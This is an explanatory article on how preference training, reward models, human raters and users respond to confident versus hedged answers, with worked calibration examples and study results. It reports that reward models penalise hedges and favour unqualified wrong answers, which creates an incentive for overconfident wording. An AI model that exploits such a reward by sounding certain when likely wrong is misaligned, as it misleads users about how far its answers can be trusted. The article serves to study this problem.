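# How reward models respond to confident and hedged language

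## Preference training, expressed certainty and calibration

A reward model is a neural network that takes a question and an answer and returns a single number meant to reflect how good the answer is. Developers of chat assistants train one on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use its scores to train a separate language model, called the policy. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is the best-known form of preference training. The scores depend on both what an answer claims and how sure it sounds. Since the policy learns to write answers that score well, a reward model that gives higher scores to a confident tone can produce an assistant that sounds sure when it is probably wrong.

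Take the question "What is the capital of Vanuatu?" The capital is Port Vila. Luganville, another town in Vanuatu, is a plausible wrong answer, and Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, used this very pair in a trivia game for human participants. Here are both answers in three wordings:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The capital is Port Vila. | The capital is Luganville. |
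| Hedged | I'm not sure, but I think it's Port Vila. | I'm not sure, but I think it's Luganville. |
| Emphatic | I'm certain it's Port Vila. | I'm certain it's Luganville. |

Linguists call the phrases that distinguish the table's rows epistemic markers. They show how committed the speaker is to a claim without changing the claim itself. "I'm not sure, but" is a hedge, or weakener, and "I'm certain" is a strengthener. An answer with neither is a plain statement. The table has one marker of each kind, but Zhou and colleagues catalogued 105 weakeners and 76 strengtheners in the output of GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models from 2023.

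A good reward should surely rank the right answers among the six above the wrong ones. Someone who has to act on the answer would also rather get Luganville with a warning than without one, and would find the same warning a small nuisance on Port Vila. OpenAI (2025), in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, which sets out how its assistants should behave, likewise asks the assistant to be forthright about its confidence and to make uncertainty clear where needed. But a reward model learns from comparisons rather than from a specification of this kind.

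### From comparisons to a score

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual pipeline. Developers start with a language model that has already learned from example answers. They sample two answers to the same question and ask a person which is better. To turn many such choices into scores, they assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one answer depends on the gap between two hidden scores:

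$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, $y_1 \succ y_2$ means the person prefers $y_1$, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to question $x$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the gap between the two scores into the probability that the person prefers $y_1$. This probability is 1/2 when the scores are equal and close to 1 when $y_1$ scores much higher than $y_2$.

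The reward model $r_\phi$, with adjustable weights $\phi$, is typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts $\phi$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the set of comparisons, $\mathbb{E}$ an average over it, $y_w$ the answer that won and $y_l$ the one that lost. The loss falls as winners pull ahead of losers.

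Suppose three out of four labellers pick the plain Port Vila answer over the hedged one. The loss is then lowest when $\sigma$ of the gap equals 0.75, so the gap is $\log 3$, about 1.1. The fitted gap therefore reflects how the vote split. Annotators do disagree in practice. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites agreement rates between annotators of 68% and 72% in two earlier RLHF projects.

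This loss does not measure whether an answer is true. If labellers who don't know the capital of Vanuatu prefer an emphatic answer of Luganville to a hesitant but correct answer of Port Vila, training raises the score of the emphatic wrong answer. The loss depends only on the differences between the scores of answers to the same question, so adding the same amount to all of those scores leaves it unchanged, as Rafailov and colleagues point out. A score of zero therefore doesn't separate true answers from false ones, and a score of 3 may mean different things on different questions.

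### From a score to a policy

The policy could now simply chase the highest score. Korbak and colleagues show why that goes badly: the best solution puts all its probability on the single top-scoring answer, and the model loses its variety and fluency. They call this distribution collapse. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

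Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to question $x$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting policy, and $D$ now supplies only questions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over answers that the policy produces: zero when the two agree, and larger as they drift apart. The positive number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. This problem has an exact solution:

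$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The formula multiplies each answer's probability under the starting policy by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then rescales using the constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as a Bayesian update, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

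The constant $Z(x)$ cancels when one compares two answers to the same question, so the ratio of their probabilities is multiplied by $\exp(\text{gap}/\beta)$. When $\beta$ is small, a mild preference in the data can therefore become a near-absolute rule in the policy. If the gap is again $\log 3$ and the starting policy writes the plain and hedged versions of the Port Vila answer equally often, the optimal policy with $\beta = 1$ writes the plain version three times as often, which matches the labellers' own ratio. With $\beta = 0.5$ the ratio is 9 to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$ it is $3^{10}$, or 59,049 to 1, so the policy almost never writes the hedged version, although a quarter of the labellers preferred it.

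Real training only approximates this optimum, and some recipes have no such penalty. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues, 2026), for example, sets $\beta$ to zero and relies on small, clipped updates and a term that keeps the policy's output varied. The formula is best treated as a guide to the direction and possible strength of a reward gap's effect.

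Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model. They solve the formula above for $r$ and substitute the result into the Bradley–Terry loss, where $Z(x)$ cancels once more. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

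Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model and instead uses the policy's log-ratio to its starting point as the reward. Labellers' preferences about tone still affect the policy, because DPO fits the same comparisons and aims at the same optimum as methods that train a reward model.

### Three carriers of confidence

"Confidence" in a language model can mean several different quantities, and much confusion in this field comes from sliding between them.

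*Token probabilities* are the model's internal numbers for how likely it was to produce each piece of "Port Vila". Users do not normally see them.

*Stated confidence* is a number or level that the model writes beside its answer, such as "Confidence: 9" on a scale from 0 to 10. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) call this verbalised confidence in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* and explicitly ask for it in the prompt.

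*Wording* is the hedges and strengtheners in the table above, or their absence.

A reward model takes only the question and the text of the answer as input, so the answer's wording and stated confidence can directly raise or lower its score. The policy's token probabilities are not an input, but preference training still changes them because the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ reweights the probability of every answer.

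### Calibration on ten answers

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy: of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence, 70% are right. Pavlenko and colleagues set out the two standard measures. Number the answers from 1 to $N$. Let $q_i$ be the confidence in answer $i$, between 0 and 1, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is the average squared difference:

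$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(q_i - c_i)^2$$

For the expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts the answers into $M$ bins by confidence, measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights for bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

$B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in it. For each bin, acc is the share of answers that are right, and conf is their average confidence. Lower is better for both measures.

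Suppose a model answers ten questions. It states 0.9 confidence on five easy ones and gets four right, and states 0.6 on five hard ones and gets two right. The gap between accuracy and confidence is |0.8 − 0.9| = 0.1 in the easy bin and |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.2 in the hard bin, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. The squared errors sum to 4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.85 for the easy questions and 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 1.40 for the hard ones, so the Brier score is 2.25 / 10 = 0.225.

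Keep the answers and change only the confidence:

| Confidence on easy / hard questions | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| 0.6 / 0.6 | 0 | 0.240 |
| 0.8 / 0.4 | 0 | 0.200 |

The model in the middle row is perfectly calibrated but close to useless. It assigns every answer 60% confidence, which matches its overall accuracy, so a user cannot tell which answers to check. Its ECE is as good as that of the model in the bottom row, which does separate easy questions from hard ones. Its Brier score is the worst in the table, behind even the overconfident model in the top row.

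ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If the model had stated 0.7 on the easy questions and 0.5 on the hard ones, it would be 0.1 too low on the first group and 0.1 too high on the second. ECE would be 0.1 with a separate bin for each group, but zero with one bin covering both, because the errors would cancel.

The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means a model minimizes its expected score only by stating the true probability. If an answer is right with probability $p$ and the model states $q$, the expected score is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$. Only the first term depends on $q$, and it is zero only when $q = p$. Researchers have built training rewards from the Brier score.

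### Why the carriers come apart

Ordinary pretraining favours calibrated token probabilities. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue roughly that if a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on 60% of them, it could lower its prediction loss by moving some probability away from its top answers. If that adjustment is easy to learn, training will probably have made it already. This depends on an assumption about what is easy to learn in training, and Nakkiran and colleagues prove parts of the argument and conjecture the rest.

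On a multiple-choice question, one token is the whole answer, and its probability can serve as the confidence. Free text is harder because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" mean the same thing but split the probability. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore sampled many answers, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share as the confidence. They tested models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. Pretrained models without further tuning were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Calibration was not reliable after instruction tuning or when the model reasoned step by step before answering. The effect of reasoning fits the theory, which requires that the model can predict its own distribution of answers before it starts to write. The effect of tuning with reinforcement learning also fits, because this tuning multiplies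 probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$ to increase reward, and no term in its objective corrects confidence to match accuracy.

Stated confidence is itself text. A model writes "90%" when that string is likely to follow such an answer, or when similar strings have earned reward, and neither condition ties the number to the model's internal probabilities. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) measured both stated confidence and token probabilities on the same answers, using five open models and four question sets. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.433 for stated confidence and about 0.31 for token probabilities. This doesn't show that token probabilities are better in general, because the result depends on the prompt. The average probability of an answer was 0.149 when read after the bare question and 0.732 when read after the prompt that had produced the answer.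 This change alone reversed which measure had the lower ECE in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. The five models are small, at 7 to 9 billion parameters, but the sensitivity to the prompt also appeared in models of up to 72 billion.

Wording is the form of expressed confidence least closely tied to probability. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) gives the example "I believe the answer is apple", which a reasonable reader could take as 30% or 70% confidence. Researchers therefore usually convert phrases to probabilities before measuring calibration. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) describes three ways to do this: using values that people assign to each phrase, fitting a mapping on a small sample, or having another language model read the phrase in context. It also warns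 that expressed confidence may reflect a learned style of communication rather than what the model has grounds to believe. Some work avoids the conversion. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports ECE for numbers but, for wording, uses Yule's Y, a coefficient of association between two yes-or-no variables. The two results are on different scales, so readers often can't directly check a claim that a model is better calibrated in numbers than in words.

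### The order a good reward should give

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, answer the question about Vanuatu for four of the six cases. Write $C$ for a correct answer, $I$ for an incorrect one, and $+U$ for an added expression of uncertainty. A good reward should satisfy

$$r(C) \;\ge\; r(C+U) \;\ge\; r(I+U) \;\ge\; r(I)$$

For a question about the capital of Vanuatu, a reward model should give the highest score to the correct answer, Port Vila, stated plainly, followed by Port Vila with a hedge, Luganville with a hedge, and Luganville stated plainly. Hedging should lower the score of a right answer and raise the score of a wrong one, but never enough to put a wrong answer above a right one. Current reward models do not follow this order.

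This ranking does not include emphatic answers. Fein and colleagues do give a corresponding rule for stated confidence, under which a higher level should win if and only if the answer is right. Applied to wording, that rule would rank "I'm certain it's Port Vila" highest and "I'm certain it's Luganville" lowest. The lowest place seems hard to dispute, but the highest is less obvious, since a user who already has the plain correct answer gains little from the emphasis.

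On a single question, the order can reward luck, because a policy that guesses Port Vila and says so plainly gets more reward than one that makes the same guess and admits to guessing. Over many questions, though, the order gives the right incentive, which is to hedge when the answer is likely enough to be wrong. Let $a = r(C) - r(C+U)$ be the reward lost by hedging a correct answer and $b = r(I+U) - r(I)$ the reward gained by hedging an incorrect one. For a policy that is right with probability $p$, hedging raises the expected reward when $(1-p)\,b > p\,a$, that is, when $p < b/(a+b)$. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, this threshold is 50%. If $b$ is three times $a$, it is 75%.

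All of this assumes that the scorer can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so Fein and colleagues state the order for a reward model that is capable at the task in question. A reward model that cannot tell whether Port Vila or Luganville is the capital cannot follow the order, because it will give the higher score to the same wording, plain or hedged, for both towns. At best, it could apply the same threshold to its own estimate of the probability that the answer is right, and score the hedged version higher whenever that estimate is below $b/(a+b)$.

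## How human raters and users respond to confident and hedged answers

If a reward model cannot identify Port Vila, rather than Luganville, as the capital of Vanuatu, the people whose ratings trained it may well not have known the answer. Its scores then depend on how those people responded to the tone. Researchers have studied both these raters and the users who later act on the answers, mostly with models from 2023.

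### Assertive answers and the errors raters miss

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, first examined which errors affect an overall quality score. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 texts (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides) for ten kinds of error. A separate group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. When Hosking and colleagues fitted the scores to the errors, a refusal to answer lowered a text's score the most, and a factual error lowered it much less. Factual errors take more work to find than refusals, and the checkers agreed less about them (0.64 against 0.94, on a coefficient where 1 is perfect agreement).

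The second experiment varied the tone. Five language models wrote 1,500 new texts, some of them under a hidden instruction. One instruction asked for a "cautious, defensive and uncertain" answer, and another told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Two more varied the complexity of the language, from words for a child to technical terms. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated quality, marked errors, and judged how assertive and complex each text was. Since the instructions might change how many errors the texts really contained, Hosking and colleagues checked a subset of 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. With refusals set aside, these shares of texts contained a factual error:

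| Hidden instruction | According to crowdworkers | According to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authors found more errors in more assertive texts, while the crowdworkers found fewer. The crowdworkers found errors at 57% of the authors' rate in cautious texts, but at only 9% of it in assertive ones. Texts that misrepresented the request showed the same pattern. Complexity made no significant difference to how many factual errors the crowdworkers counted, so they weren't simply impressed by anything that sounded learned.

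The percentages in the authors' column are rough. Three hundred examples over five conditions is about sixty each, and the percentages match 6 errors in 48 cautious texts and 14 in 57 assertive ones. A difference of that size could be chance, and the checkers knew what they were hoping to find. Hosking and colleagues say that their ratings are not strictly unbiased, and suggest that cautious texts had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims. But the result holds as long as assertive texts were no more accurate than cautious ones, because the crowdworkers marked less than a third as many errors in them.

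The instructions told these crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of texts, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent under three minutes examining two texts for seven kinds of error.

Two results suggest that raters also preferred the assertive texts, but both are weaker evidence than they seem. The first is that perceived assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with the quality score. The form used to judge assertiveness headed the question "Persuasiveness", so part of the correlation may only mean that people find good answers persuasive. The second is that the cautious instruction produced the worst-rated texts. Besides adding hedges, this instruction raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model given the instruction wrote that it didn't know much about it and explained ordinary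 gin instead, so a rater could fairly mark the answer down for its content.

Hosking and colleagues also report what they call preliminary evidence that RLHF makes answers more assertive. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Command 52B at the same quality score. Cohere, where two of the three authors worked, had also tuned Command on preference scores, but the model did not generate new answers for reward during training. The comparison is therefore between two ways of using human preferences, in models that also differ in size and many other respects. It suggests that answers of equal quality can differ in assertiveness, but it is weak evidence of how much of the assertiveness RLHF caused.

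### Hedges in preference data

The preference data that developers actually used is a better place to look for a dislike of hedging itself. Zhou and colleagues counted epistemic markers in four datasets used to train an open reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source assistant project. One dataset contains answers to web questions, another contains summaries, and a third contains Anthropic's dialogues on helpfulness and harmlessness. The fourth is called "Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise", which suggests that people may not have made all of its choices.

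| Share of texts with | Chosen texts | Rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| A hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| A strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Hedges and expressions of emphatic certainty are both significantly more common in rejected texts. In direct comparisons, raters preferred plain texts to hedged or emphatic ones. They chose plain texts 9% more often than emphatic ones, and they chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones.

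These are small gaps. Among all the texts that contain a hedge, about 53% lost their comparison and 47% won. If a reward model learned just that split, the score gap between an unhedged and a hedged answer would be $\log(5.02/4.47)$, about 0.12, where the three-to-one vote on Port Vila gave 1.1. At $\beta = 0.1$ even that would multiply the odds against the hedged version by about three. (The OpenAssistant reward model in fact penalised hedges much more heavily than these counts would suggest.)

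These counts are also correlational. People and models tend to hedge where they know less, and their answers there are more likely to be thin or wrong, so raters who cared only about accuracy could have produced the same counts. Zhou and colleagues didn't check whether the hedged texts were worse in other ways, so the counts can't separate a dislike of hedging from a dislike of bad answers.

Newer work lets the patterns come out of the data instead of counting chosen phrases. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, trained a small network on each of seven datasets to reduce the difference between two answers to a few recurring features. A language model then described each feature in words, and a regression estimated how much it moved an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant. Four of the datasets have features that bear on confidence:

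| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects, where the other is direct | −14% |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8% |
| PRISM (conversations about values) | Asserts definitive opinions, where the other is neutral | −8% |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the person's circumstances | +1% |

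The effect in the first row looks far stronger than in Zhou and colleagues' counts, although both studies include Anthropic's dialogues. This is probably because the feature covers both answers like "I'm not sure, but it's Port Vila" and replies that dodge the question. In PRISM, by contrast, raters marked down firm opinions, and they marked down refusals to give a personal opinion on controversial topics even more, by 14%. The tone people want seems to depend a good deal on what they have asked.

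*Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* applied a similar method to six datasets and also lists a dislike of uncertainty among the concepts it found. But in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), human raters slightly disfavored answers that emphasize concrete structures and measurable processes over flexibility or "embracing uncertainty". That feature is probably as much about outlook on life as about admitting ignorance, so it doesn't contradict the other results. A label such as "uncertainty" only loosely describes what raters were responding to.

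We can't tell from these results whether raters treat hedges on right answers differently from hedges on wrong ones, because Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers before they began. A question about the capital of Vanuatu, for example, would have been excluded.

### What users do with a confident answer

To study users, Zhou and colleagues built a trivia game around an imaginary AI agent called Marvin. They chose questions about the national capitals that players of an online quiz site most often get wrong, so that participants would have to rely on Marvin's words rather than their own knowledge.

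In the simplest version, 25 people saw 106 questions, each with only the opening of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's...", and decided whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later. They relied on Marvin 89% of the time after strengtheners, 86% after plain openings and 10% after hedges. For individual phrases, the rate was 4% after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 64% after "I believe it's" and 88% after "I'm sure it's". Because participants saw no answers, these figures measure only how people read the phrases. The near tie between plain and emphatic openings matters most for training, because it means a policy can sound certain to users just by leaving out hedges.

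The interactive versions ran for 50 rounds and gave feedback after each. Participants earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and got nothing for looking the answer up. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong. Each version had 25 new participants, but Zhou and colleagues dropped the worst-scoring fifth to screen out people who weren't trying.

When Marvin used strengtheners only with right answers and hedges only with wrong ones, participants soon learned the pattern. After about 20 rounds, they relied on 99% of the strengthened answers and about 1% of the hedged ones. Over the whole game, they made the right decision 97% of the time.

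In the overconfident version, Marvin gave five wrong answers with a strengthener during the first 20 rounds, such as "I'm sure the capital of Vanuatu is Luganville." Participants relied on such answers 73% of the time, and their accuracy in those rounds was 76%. Accuracy recovered only to 86% over the next 30 rounds, when Marvin's markers were reliable again. The errors also made hedges less effective at discouraging reliance. Participants relied on 9% of hedged answers, compared with 3% in the comparison group, even though every answer Marvin hedged in this version was wrong.

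Five misplaced hedges on right answers did more damage at first, lowering accuracy to 66%, but almost none later, when accuracy returned to 98%. One possible explanation is that someone who looks up an answer that was right all along misses only the chance of a point, while someone who relied on "I'm sure" and lost a point has a reason to doubt the phrase from then on. The experiment measured the lasting effect but not its cause.

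Zhou and colleagues say participants in the overconfident version relied too much on the strengthened answers, since they accepted 81% of them in the early rounds, when only 66% were right. But under the game's scoring, relying on an answer that is right 66% of the time still earns about a third of a point on average. A participant who didn't know the capitals would therefore have done best by relying on every strengthened answer, even in those early rounds. If the participants made a mistake, it was losing too much trust afterwards.

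All the participants lived in the United States, and their pay didn't depend on their score. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extends the question to languages other than English. It also shows that readers don't fully agree on how certain an answer sounds, even after careful screening. A single annotator matched the others' category 79% to 93% of the time.

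### The confidence heuristic and raters who cannot check

Psychologists call the tendency to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge the confidence heuristic. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) found a limit to it in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*. An error in testimony damaged witnesses' credibility more when they had been confident about it, so after an error, a less confident witness could seem more credible than a more confident one. People were apparently judging whether a speaker's confidence could be trusted, and found the speaker less credible when it couldn't.

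People penalize advisers for being confident and wrong only if they discover the error. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested this in *Cheap Talk and Credibility*. When people learned how accurate their advisers had been, they gave confident but inaccurate advisers low credibility ratings. When that information was missing or cost money, confident advisers were persuasive whether or not they were accurate. People were also less interested in buying a confident adviser's track record, which would have revealed any inaccuracy.

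Raters are mostly in the second situation. The participants in Zhou and colleagues' game learned to read the markers so well because they found out after every round whether Marvin had been right. A rater who picks "I'm certain it's Luganville" moves on to the next pair without finding out whether the answer was correct. Wrong answers also can't damage an adviser's reputation with the rater, because the answers arrive without a history and often come from several different models.

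A rater who knows nothing about the subject does better by choosing the confident answer. When Zhou and colleagues put four-option questions to nine models from 2023, answers with strengtheners (phrases such as "I'm certain") were right 53% of the time and those with hedges 32%. But developers create a problem when they train on such choices, because a policy can add "I'm certain" to any answer, right or wrong, and the phrase becomes a less reliable sign of correctness the more often it does so.

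Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, doubt that many ratings are preferences at all. They cite sixty years of survey research to argue that people with no view on a question will still answer it, often by forming a preference on the spot from whatever cues are available. In one of the two datasets they examined, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the prompts. Their evidence concerns harm and contested values, and they accept that raters probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. But neither answer looks clearly better to a rater who has never heard of Luganville, and tone is one of the few cues left. Ghafouri and colleagues also note that survey results change dramatically when people can answer "I don't know". The Bradley–Terry comparison has no such option, so it gives a guess based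 on tone the same weight as a judgement based on knowledge.

### Do raters choose confident wrong answers over hedged right ones?

Some writers treat raters' preference for confident answers as settled. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025), a philosophical essay on why language models bluff, states that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over a hedged, accurate one. It cites Stiennon and colleagues (2020), who used human feedback to train models to summarise texts. That study is an odd source for a comparison of hedged and confident answers to questions, and much of DeVilling's argument about what RLHF rewards depends on the claim.

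A direct test would show people "I'm certain it's Luganville" next to "I'm not sure, but I think it's Port Vila", ask which answer is better, and record who knew that Port Vila is the capital of Vanuatu. None of the studies above does this. Hosking and colleagues come closest, because they changed the tone and measured which errors people noticed. But they let the content change along with the tone, and they didn't pair right answers with wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues' preference counts don't account for whether the texts were true. Their game includes right and wrong answers, but participants accepted or declined a single answer instead of choosing between two.

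Hosking and colleagues also cite a study of programming questions by Kabir and colleagues (2023). People in that study preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, and 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. These two figures alone don't show that people preferred any incorrect answers, because the other 48% had no errors and people could have preferred only those.

Recent studies of how people judge uncertain wording deliberately exclude correctness. In *MetaFaith* (2025), three graduate students compared sets of answers on 120 examples and picked the set that conveyed the model's confidence more helpfully and reliably. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) gave its annotators a similar task and told them that correctness should not affect their verdict. These designs can show which hedges people prefer,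 but not how raters choose between a hedged answer and a confident, incorrect one.

So the claim is an inference, and how plausible it is depends on how many raters know the answer. Suppose a share $k$ of them know the capital and always pick the right answer, while the rest go by tone and pick the emphatic answer with probability $s$. Emphatic Luganville then beats hedged Port Vila with probability

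$$(1-k)\,s$$

If $s$ is 0.9, Luganville wins a majority of the votes whenever fewer than 44% of raters know the capital. If a fifth of them know it, Luganville gets 72% of the votes. A confident wrong answer about the capital of France would almost never win, because nearly everyone knows the right one. The value of 0.9 is a guess. People in the trivia game relied on answers with strengtheners about that often, but their alternative was to look the answer up, and none of these studies measured how often people who don't know the answer prefer an emphatic answer to a hedged one.

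## How reward models score hedged, plain and emphatic answers

Reward models are easier to test than raters, because a researcher can submit one answer in several wordings and compare the scores. Zhou and colleagues did this in 2023 with the OpenAssistant reward model, whose training data had slightly more hedges in rejected texts than in chosen ones. The model is based on DeBERTa, a small language model that processes text but doesn't generate it. Their test used 183 question–answer pairs about the capitals of countries and 30 wordings that chat models often produce. The table shows the average scores and how often people in the trivia study relied on each kind of wording.

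| Wording | Average reward | People relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.03 | 86% |
| Emphatic | 0.82 | 89% |
| Hedged | −1.86 | 10% |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap of 5.9 between plain and hedged answers means that a rater would pick the plain answer 99.7% of the time. The counts in the preference data implied a gap of about 0.12, so the reward model's penalty for hedging is about fifty times as large.

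Zhou and colleagues describe this as a bias towards certainty. That fits the low scores for hedged answers, but emphatic answers also scored 3.2 points below plain ones, which corresponds to losing 96% of comparisons. "It's Port Vila" beat "I'm certain it's Port Vila" by more than "I'm certain it's Port Vila" beat "I'm not sure, maybe it's Port Vila". People relied on plain and emphatic wording almost equally, so the reward model wasn't simply giving higher scores to answers that sound surer.

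Emphatic answers may have scored low partly because some were in awkward English. The wordings that Zhou and colleagues tested on people include "With completely certain it's" and "It is certain it's", which a reward model could score lower for their grammar. If some of these were among the thirty, the average for emphasis would be too low. The paper also gives "I think it's" as an example of a response, so it is unclear whether the responses always named a capital. The reward model is also weak. When Fein and colleagues later gave it pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems, it scored the correct one higher 49.5% of the time, no better than chance.

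### Hedged answers in newer reward models

Fein and colleagues tested the OpenAssistant model again, alongside four newer ones. Three are Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which share a training procedure but start from different language models. The Allen Institute for AI made the fourth. At the time, Skywork-Llama-8B ranked first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model gives the best of several responses the highest score.

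The questions came from four datasets: 13,542 from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects; 7,468 school maths problems from GSM8K-MC; 5,567 from 18 BigBench tasks; and 738 from PlausibleQA, where the wrong answers are chosen to be tempting. Unlike the work by Zhou and colleagues, the study varied correctness as well as wording. A plain answer read "The answer is Luganville." The hedged version read "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Luganville," and every hedged answer used this template.

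Raw scores aren't comparable between these reward models. On RewardBench 2, for example, the average gap between chosen and rejected responses is 2.8 points for AllenAI-Llama-8B and 10.7 for Skywork-Qwen-8B. Win rates avoid the problem. These are the shares of questions on which a hedged wrong answer outscored the same wrong answer without the hedge:

| Reward model | GSM8K-MC | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
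|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 26.7% | 37.6% | 31.2% | 38.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.8% | 2.9% | 6.0% | 10.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3.3% | 6.1% | 23.9% | 16.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 5.6% | 28.3% | 62.6% | 8.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.7% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 10.0% |

A good reward model would score the hedged wrong answer above the plain one close to 100% of the time in every cell, and one that ignored the hedge would do so around 50% of the time. In 19 of the 20 cells, the plain wrong answer scored higher more often, and on maths problems the newer models almost never scored the hedged one higher.

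The exception is AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, a dataset with wrong answers much like Luganville in the Vanuatu question. On such questions, this model can score "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Luganville" above the plain version. It did the reverse on the other three datasets, so it doesn't score wrong answers higher in general when they are hedged.

It matters even more for the policy whether a hedge can make a right answer lose to a wrong one. The next table shows how often the right answer won when the wrong answer was plain. The first column adds the drop that Fein and colleagues report for each model, and the middle column is the average across the four datasets, weighted equally.

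| Reward model | Right answer plain | Right answer hedged | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 40.1% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 58.7% | 28.1% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 76.2% | 53.1% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 74.7% | 52.1% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 72.8% | 45.7% | 27.1 |

The average drop is 22.6 percentage points. In 15 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the hedged right answer scored below the plain wrong one more often than above it.

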